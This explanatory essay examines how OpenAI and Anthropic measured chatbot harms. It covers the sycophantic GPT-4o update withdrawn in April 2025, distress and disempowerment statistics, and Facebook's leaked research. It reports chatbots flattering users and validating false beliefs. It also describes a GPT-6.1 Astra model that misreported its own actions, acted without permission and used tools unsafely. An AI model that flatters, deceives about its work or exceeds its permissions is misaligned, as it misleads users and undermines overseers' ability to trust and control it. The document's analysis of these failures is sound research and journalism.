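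Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT was better or worse for them than no chatbot. On average they became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both changes. The trial also did not test sycophancy, since the engaging voice was more expressive and responsive but was not instructed to agree with people. The trial's 28 days may be too short for emotional changes to appear, according to Phang and colleagues, and many A/B tests are even shorter.

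Four OpenAI employees co-wrote the trial paper, dated March 2025. They therefore knew, a month before the flattering update in April, that the heaviest users tended to be the most dependent. They did not know that a change to the chatbot could cause that dependence.

### How OpenAI counted users in distress

For its October 2025 estimates of users in distress, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to recognising signs of distress in conversations and had outside clinicians review the guides. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations that took place after GPT-5 was released in August. Besides its estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment, OpenAI reported that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users show more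 than one of these signs, so adding up the categories would count them more than once.

A problem can look more or less alarming depending on whether a company counts users or messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07 percent of weekly users but in 0.01 percent of messages. Both estimates can be accurate, because most messages from a person in crisis may contain no sign of it. If a company published only the share of messages, its problem would seem one seventh the size.

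When a condition is rare, the false alarms that OpenAI warned about can outnumber the real cases. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in danger, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag 90 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If the company counted every flag as a real case, its estimate would be about 11 times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be false alarms. A company that knows how often its classifier errs can correct for this, but OpenAI's post does not give those error rates. The classifier will also miss some people who need help, which lowers the estimate.

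This is a smaller problem for an A/B test, because false alarms should be about equally common in both groups. If the analyst's classifier also flagged 20 harmless users in each group, she would count 34 and 44 instead of 14 and 24. The gap would still be 10, but z would drop from 1.6 to 1.1, so she would need a larger test. The larger risk is that the update might change the number of false alarms. Phang and colleagues warn that a chatbot's personality can affect their results, because they run many of their classifiers on the chatbot's own replies. A version that was merely warmer might then look more harmful than it was.

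OpenAI also announced that the updated GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. This figure measures the chatbot's behaviour, not how many users were in distress. It is also relative, and OpenAI did not give the starting rate in its post. A 65 percent fall could take bad replies from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

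Deciding which replies are bad also involves judgment. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. On difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies meeting OpenAI's standards rose even more sharply, from 27 to 92 percent. But OpenAI says in its technical addendum on these tests that it built them around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

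### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, wrote in the *New York Times* that same week that the statistics were a good first step but did not show whether anything had improved. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes his complaint that OpenAI published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Altman had recently announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotic content for adults. Adler wanted evidence that the problems had been mitigated before OpenAI allowed the erotic content. In the version of his essay published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he proposes regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way.

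OpenAI had anticipated part of this in its post. It compared the chatbot's replies with those of the August version and called repeated measurement an important way to track progress. But it warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools would change. Platformer, whose article *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* includes an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, also hoped for updated figures within six months or a year.

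Adler is right that a single prevalence estimate from after the August release cannot show whether fewer people were in distress than in the spring, when the more flattering versions were in use. To keep estimates comparable as its classifiers change, OpenAI could run each new classifier on a sample of older conversations, or run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months. Current employees would know whether it has done so. Adler left in 2024, so his criticism rests on what OpenAI published and on his experience of such work, and a careful reader of the post could have made the same objection.

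Futurism reports that he also ran safety classifiers on the transcript of one user, Brooks, to measure how sycophantic ChatGPT's replies were. OpenAI and MIT have published the instructions for their own classifiers, so other outside researchers can apply them to any transcript a user shares, but not to the millions that users don't share.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues had that kind of access. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a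 conversation could disempower a person in one of these ways.

This is a wider category than user manipulation. Many of these users had asked Claude to judge their partner or write a difficult message for them, and then used its answers. Anthropic's own summary of the study stresses that users were not being passively manipulated. But a chatbot can exploit someone's wish for certainty even when that person invites it to. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with them.

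One Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The screening kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations in a test sample. More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because rating a "moderate" case "severe" would count as agreement.

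Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the beliefs category.

The reported rate depends heavily on the severity threshold and on the topic of conversation. Anthropic's summary puts mild potential to distort beliefs at about one conversation in 60 and moderate potential at one in 245. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

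The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs involving beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and signs involving actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

The team also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories, and this held across topics. The main exception, again, was conversations in which users regretted acting on what Claude had written. Anyone who used low ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore have missed most of them, although each rating applied to a whole conversation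 rather than a particular reply.

An earlier Anthropic analysis shows how easily this can mislead. It found that people who came to Claude for advice or companionship usually sounded more positive by the end of the conversation, which Anthropic took to suggest that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. That may be true of most such conversations, but people may also sound happier after being told that their conspiracy theory is correct.

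Sharma and colleagues then checked whether training would make the problem worse. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and scored the answers with a standard Anthropic preference model. Picking the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The preference model thus favored such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

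The study also includes something close to the comparable series Adler wanted from OpenAI. The researchers applied the same classifiers to rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. However, the increase was gradual, and the researchers could not say what caused it. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. They may also have rated fewer ordinary conversations as Claude made fewer plain mistakes, leaving a larger share of troubling ones in the sample. A consistent series can show that a rate has changed, but finding the cause requires comparing randomly chosen groups. An employee who ran these classifiers on both halves of an A/B test could fill in the analyst's table with real numbers.

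### What the company does not measure

In the spring of 2025, an OpenAI employee with full access to the company's data could have looked up how many people returned to ChatGPT each day and each week, but not how many were in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. When the A/B test of the April update showed that users were more likely to return, the company had no count of distressed users to compare with that result.

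This gap may not have been deliberate. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before the work with MIT, which one of the researchers described to the *Times* as "going into the darkness". The company has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Deleting old chats protects users' privacy, but it also makes some gaps permanent, because nobody can go back and count a harm that the company thought of too late. Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend with rated conversations, which the company keeps for longer.

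Other harms never enter the data. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they could not follow someone who became more dependent over months. Dana's failed shop would not appear in any of these records unless she wrote to the chatbot about it. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses that address their own questions, and it has run a pilot in which three institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data. Outside researchers can widen the range of questions, but they can work only with the data the company has kept.

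If nobody had run the classifier in the analyst's test, she would know that the return rate had gone up but nothing about the 24 users, and she could not supply that count later. She might still remember whether a colleague had proposed collecting it before the release and what answer the colleague got.

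## What OpenAI staff noticed about flattery and what the company decided

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional manipulation five years before the flattering update of April 2025, before ChatGPT existed. Most of what the public knows about their warnings comes from the account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, a few days after it withdrew the update, and from a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries that November. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked not to be named because they feared losing their jobs.

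### The Replika debate

By 2020, outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model. One was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot companion. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said many users fell in love with their companions. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely. Steven Adler recalled that after Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

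Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then debated companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

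Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She spoke under her own name about a debate conducted in memos, so an investigator with access to them could check her account. Her statement is evidence that some staff had recognised the general danger years before ChatGPT became popular, but not that the managers who approved an update in 2025 had read those memos or expected that update to hurt anyone.

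In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, told a *Times* columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI's staff discussed how such models might manipulate people. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. That feature prompted the study with MIT, which found that the heaviest users tended to be the most dependent.

The safety researchers behind the study suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI took up the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The doubts were reasonable, since the main finding was a correlation. But a reminder to take a break is a small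 burden, and a company can reasonably offer one on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a product.

### How HH won

By the spring of 2025, the product team judged ChatGPT partly by how many people came back each day or week. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said in an interview that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use. The decision was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it.

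Turley oversaw the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers planned to add several changes, including better memory, fresher data and the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. The engineers combined the changes in many slightly different versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

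Neither OpenAI nor the reporters published the size of that increase or the number of users in the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase was large or whether chance could explain it.

HH also had to pass OpenAI's other checks. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. The company mainly used its few tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception to track progress. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

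On 15 April, nine days before it began releasing HH, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its list of severe risks to check before a release, according to Georgetown Law. The timing looks bad, but a test for large-scale manipulation might not have caught a chatbot that flattered people one at a time.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a new version to see how it feels. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively. OpenAI then had to decide whether to trust HH's good results on nearly every measurement or the impressions of a few people whose job was to notice such problems.

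OpenAI went with the measurements and began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April. It finished the next day, when Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The Georgetown technologists wanted to know who had authorised the release, but neither OpenAI's account nor the investigation names that person.

### Four days in public

Complaints began almost immediately. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other users started baiting it. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished in 2026 by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

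By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Users liked HH in the A/B test and hated it a few days later, but these were probably different people doing different things. The test averaged the reactions of users who had ordinary conversations and saw only their own. The protest came from users Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal, who posted their most ridiculous examples and could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. Many quieter users may have gone on liking HH.

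The version that OpenAI restored is stronger evidence of this. Staff called it GG, it dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses". But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman himself had written on X made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the *Journal* also reported that the March version was still sycophantic. OpenAI made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people because going back further would have meant losing its gains in maths, science and coding.

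OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its flattery was too crude to miss, and brought back GG, which had been the default for about a month before HH. HH was public too briefly to explain cases in which people lost touch with reality for weeks or months. The *Times* reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but did not sort these cases by version. GG's flattery may have contributed to some of them, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to test this.

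### Two accounts of one decision

OpenAI and the reporters agree on the outline of the HH decision but differ in how much they reveal about the staff's warning. Most of what the investigation adds comes from unnamed people.

| Claim | OpenAI, May 2025 | Source given by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test liked HH | Confirms | Four unnamed employees |
| They were also more likely to return daily | Mentions only "positive signals" | Four unnamed employees |
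| Some expert staff thought HH felt off | Confirms | One unnamed member of Model Behavior |
| Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy | Does not mention | Three unnamed employees |
| Too much weight on users' approval caused the flattery | One likely cause among several | None given |

In an unusually candid account, OpenAI admitted that launching the update because of positive signals from users was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It also explained what went wrong better than the reporters did. They blamed only the weight given to conversations that users liked, while OpenAI blamed several changes together and called this an early assessment.

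The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to the three employees, the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI also wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it may not have counted a Slack channel as part of formal testing. Or the testers may have described excessive praise without using the word "sycophancy", and a manager may have later recorded their complaint as one about tone.

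The difference matters because it changes what the decision-makers knew. They released a version with a known fault if they had read a channel full of examples of flattery, but underestimated a vague warning if they had heard only that HH felt slightly off. The channel's messages, with their dates and a list of its members, would probably show which happened. The channel probably existed, since three people remember it, but the article doesn't quote any of the messages or report who read them.

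The number of sources can also mislead. Four employees who say that HH's users returned more often may all have seen the same chart. If so, they confirm that the chart existed but add little evidence that it was right. In this case, OpenAI's admission that the test had gone well makes the claim more believable.

Users noticed on their own that ChatGPT had started flattering them. But only OpenAI and the people who worked there could reveal that staff had objected before the launch and that the company had gone ahead because test users were happy.

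The Model Behavior team was right about HH even though the A/B test and most of the formal tests favoured it, but this one case doesn't show that such teams are usually right. HH became famous because the warning came true, and neither account records how often the team had disliked a version that then caused no trouble. If the team objected to every second candidate, a manager had some reason to discount its objections. An employee who had sat through a year of these reviews could say how often this happened, which would be more useful than another description of HH.

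### Code orange

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users were upset, and some felt they had lost a friend. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Staff had credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. People involved in its training told the *Journal* that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model.

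In October, Turley sent all employees a message declaring a "Code Orange", which Gizmodo places one step below a code red. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Their accounts are better evidence than impressions of the company's mood would be, because they described a written text that anyone at OpenAI could have checked.

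OpenAI could meet its target of 5 percent more daily users with faster answers or better image tools, without making ChatGPT more flattering. But Turley named the safer personality as part of the problem in his message, which gave staff a reason to make the chatbot warmer. That same month, Altman announced that users would be able to choose a friendlier ChatGPT.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the company's interest in return rates, describing the aim as "healthy engagement". She said that the company looks at whether people return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The attachment that worried OpenAI's researchers can also help users. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

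HH is the difficult case for this defence, because people came back to it more often, yet within days OpenAI had concluded that it should never have released it. By October, OpenAI had measurements of sycophancy, which it had lacked in April. To judge the Code Orange, an outsider would need to know whether staff used these measurements to test each change made to reach the target, and whether any change that raised daily use failed the test.

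### Code red

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff the "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and that work on other projects, including AI agents and advertising, would have to wait.

The practice is less alarming than the name "code red" suggests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had done this before when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told a Fortune conference (2025) that much of the effort went into improving the models faster in certain areas. Both men spoke on the record, but they had good reason to make the memo sound routine.

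The delay to advertising is slight evidence against the idea that Altman simply wanted to make money from people's attention, at least in the short term. The request for "better use of user signals", which Tangermann took from the *Journal*'s reporting, is more worrying because a signal of this kind had contributed to HH's flattery only seven months earlier. But OpenAI had also promised to change how it decided on launches, and it could use such signals at less risk if a review could stop a flattering version.

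### Did concerns about behaviour block a launch?

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced HH in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle.

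OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives the company's figures for GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. Staff lacked this kind of information in April 2025, though having it doesn't prevent a company from releasing a sycophantic model.

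The clearest sign that OpenAI would hold back a model for its behaviour came in September 2026, when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for the *Journal*, Zeff (2026) interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Deception was on the May 2025 list. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

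That decision was easier than the one about HH in one respect. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on formal tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want), so nobody had to overrule good test results because of a feeling. The problems also concerned work the model did for users and had little to do with flattery.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another change to the company's review, which now includes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI added them because GPT-6 Astra was so capable at hacking and at acting on its own. The company also tested how the model handles emotional reliance in users under 18, and the model did better than its predecessor on deliberately difficult cases.

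OpenAI's decision about erotic conversations was closer to the old Replika debate. After Altman announced the feature in October 2025, the company's advisers warned that it could lead to compulsive use and emotional dependence. The system for keeping minors out had an error rate of 12 percent, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from all three groups. Android Authority reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

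Staff had worried about unhealthy attachment, and this time the company did not go ahead with the feature. But investors also objected, and the danger to minors might have been enough to stop it even without any concern about adults. Only people involved in the decision could say how much the staff's view counted.

OpenAI's public explanation for retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 was incomplete. The company said that traffic had dwindled and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI (2026) also said it had brought GPT-4o back the previous summer because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models. But people briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that officials gave another reason in internal meetings: the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Altman had already said publicly in October that GPT-4o was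 harming some users, but the unnamed sources added that this concern had influenced the decision to retire it.

With HH, OpenAI had to choose between releasing a version that users preferred in an A/B test and heeding the unease of a few staff. It did not face that choice in any of these cases. It may have faced it again and rejected the more flattering version, but only the employees involved would know.

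## What Frances Haugen's Facebook documents proved and what followed

The argument over what OpenAI's managers knew about HH depends on messages that the public has never read. Four years earlier, Frances Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages of research reports, presentations and staff discussions before leaving her job at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. So outsiders could compare what Facebook's staff had written privately with what its executives had told the public.

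### Three routes out of the company

Before joining Facebook in 2019, Haugen had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp, mostly on systems that rank and recommend content. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, she says she took the job because someone close to her had been radicalised online. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Neither job involved Instagram's teenage users, but employees could read many of other teams' reports on the company's internal network, so she could photograph them.

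EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), an account by a privacy advocacy group, reports that Haugen leaked documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and testified to Congress. Each route offered something the others lacked. The *Journal*'s reporters, who began publishing in September 2021, could ask Facebook and other employees about the documents. The SEC polices what companies tell investors and can demand records, and Haugen's complaints accused Facebook of making public statements that its own research contradicted. Congress gave her a public hearing on 5 October. Her lawyers also sent Congress redacted copies of the documents, and a group of news organisations obtained these and published many more stories.

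Facebook answered that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody, and had never attended a meeting where top executives made a decision. It added that she had told senators several times that she did not work on the subjects they were asking about. These are fair reasons to discount her opinions about executives' motives, but they do little to weaken the evidence in the documents. Facebook itself soon published two of the Instagram presentations, which ended any doubt that they were genuine.

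Haugen's broadest charge was that "Facebook consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". The documents can't prove "consistently", because she chose which ones to copy and they may not be a fair sample of the company's decisions. Even her selection includes cases where Facebook gave something up.

### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", by which he meant exchanges between people who knew each other, over videos and articles that people viewed passively. The documents Haugen copied discuss the change, though her written statement does not. The *Journal* described those documents in September 2021.

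Facebook scored interactions with points. A like earned 1 point. A reaction, such as the heart or the angry face, earned 5, and so did resharing a post without adding text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Without the multipliers, a photograph of a new puppy that gets 100 likes and two long comments scores 100 + 2 × 30 = 160 points. A post insulting a political party that gets only 20 likes, but also 10 angry faces and 10 long comments, scores 20 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 370. The score would be the same whether the ten comments were a thoughtful discussion or a hostile argument. A feed that ranks posts by predicted interactions will therefore tend to place the insulting post above the puppy photograph.

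Facebook's data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents, because attacks now spread further than posts about policy. An executive at the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive articles were the ones doing well. The parties and BuzzFeed had their own interests, and a count of toxic reshares cannot show whether anyone became angrier as a result. But these separate groups had noticed similar effects from different information.

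The clearest evidence comes from the angry-face reaction, because Facebook changed how much it counted in ranking posts and observed the effects. In 2018 the company cut the reaction's value from five likes to four. According to an October 2021 *Washington Post* report, its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook cut the value to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. The safer setting seems not to have hurt the company in this case, yet Facebook took about three years to adopt it.

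A larger proposal concerned reshares that passed in long chains from one stranger to the next, which staff called "downstream" interactions. The feed gave extra weight to posts that it predicted would spread this way. Facebook had removed this boost for posts about politics and health, and in April 2020 its integrity staff proposed removing it more widely. According to an internal note of the discussion with Zuckerberg, he did not think the company could "go broad" with the change, and would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

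Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which were growing in some countries long before 2018. The documents do not contradict this. They also suggest mixed motives for the change. Facebook cited research that talking with friends was better for people than scrolling, but its staff had also worried that users were commenting and resharing less during 2017. The note of April 2020 is narrower evidence, but more useful for an insider's purposes, because it records which fix staff proposed, who heard the proposal, and what consideration counted against it.

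### What Instagram asked teenage girls

The documents about Instagram caused more public anger than those about the feed. The Wall Street Journal reported that company researchers had given five presentations on teenagers' mental health over 18 months and had concluded that some of the problems were specific to Instagram. The dispute centred on two presentations from late 2019.

One of Haugen's documents described a survey of 22,410 people in six countries, a figure given in *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a web page that collects the leaked slides. *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the version that Facebook released with its own notes, explains the design. The survey asked each person six yes-or-no questions, picked at random, each about whether they had experienced a particular difficulty in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. People who answered yes to at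 least one then got further questions about a single difficulty, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, published many of the answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, the company's main reply to the *Journal*. The table gives the answers of teenage girls who said they had the problem. For body image and suicidal thoughts, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

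| Problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

A slide summarized the first row as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", the sentence that made the research famous.

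The research in the other presentation, "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", began with focus groups of 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain who already struggled with body image, self-esteem or low mood. Without prompting, they blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. The researchers then surveyed about 2,600 teenagers in the two countries. According to *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary of the slides by the campaign group Fairplay, about one in five said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the American teenagers traced the thoughts to Instagram.

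Later studies were much bigger. Euronews (2021) describes a survey of 100,000 people in nine countries in March and April 2020 about social comparison, or measuring oneself against others. Celebrities' posts tended to make people feel worse, while their Stories, which disappear after a day and look less polished, tended to make people feel better. Another survey, in February 2021, reached 50,590 people in ten countries.

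### How far Facebook's reply succeeds

Raychoudhury first objected that the one in three were girls who had already reported a problem with body image, which the slide's headline left out. She was right about the slide, which Facebook's own staff had written. She was less fair to the *Journal*, which she accused of omitting the same qualification. Later in the sentence she quotes, the *Journal* explained that the slide summarised research about "teen girls who experience the issues".

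Her point about sample size is stronger. Fewer than 150 girls, spread across six countries, answered the questions about body image. Even with a perfect random sample of 150, the 95 percent confidence interval around 32.5 percent would run from about 25 to 40 percent. Body image was the only one of 12 problems for which more girls chose "worse" than "better", but with so few girls, that gap of about 10 points has a *z* score of roughly 1.7, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96. A careful researcher would have called it a warning that deserved a larger study. The company later ran larger studies, so "only 40 teens" and "fewer than 150" describe only the weakest parts of the research.

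Facebook also stressed that none of this measured cause and effect, since the survey asked people to judge Instagram's effect on them. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* makes the same criticism and concludes that the slides are not the "smoking gun" of the news reports. In Arab News' *Celebrity Instagram content linked to negative feelings, Facebook researchers say*, a spokesman said the celebrities listed in the 2020 survey had more than 30 million followers each, so people who felt good and people who felt bad would both have seen them often. These points are correct, but they apply equally to the favourable answers. If girls cannot reliably tell whether Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies, they cannot reliably tell whether it made them less lonely either. Yet Raychoudhury dismissed the unfavourable answers as perception and then offered the favourable ones as evidence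 that Instagram helps.

The favourable answers are real findings, and the *Journal* gave them too little space. Among teenage girls who had felt sad, more than six times as many said Instagram helped as said it hurt. But the benefit to some girls does not cancel the harm to others. If a medicine relieved 38 percent of suicidal patients and made 13 percent worse, a regulator would want to know who the 13 percent were and whether the manufacturer could protect them. Raychoudhury preferred a different figure: about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, or about 26 people, had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. That is compatible with the *Journal*'s 13 and 6 percent, which are shares of only those teenagers who had such thoughts.

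She also wrote that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say Instagram improved how they felt about their lives than to say it made them feel worse. Her footnote counts 346 Americans who reported an improvement and 137 who reported the opposite, a ratio of about two and a half to one. The exaggeration is small, but readers could catch it only because the leak had forced Facebook to release the numbers.

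Facebook's reply is weakest on secrecy. Raychoudhury denied that the company had hidden the research and said it had discussed the good and bad effects of social media for years. It had also published some studies, including *Social Comparison and Facebook*, a survey of 38,000 people in 18 countries in which one in five recalled a recent post that had made them feel worse about themselves. But in August 2021, weeks before the leak, two senators asked Facebook for its internal findings on young people's mental health. The company replied with a letter that omitted the Instagram studies, and explained that it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion. It released the two presentations on 29 September, after the *Journal* had described them and the day before its head of safety was due to testify.

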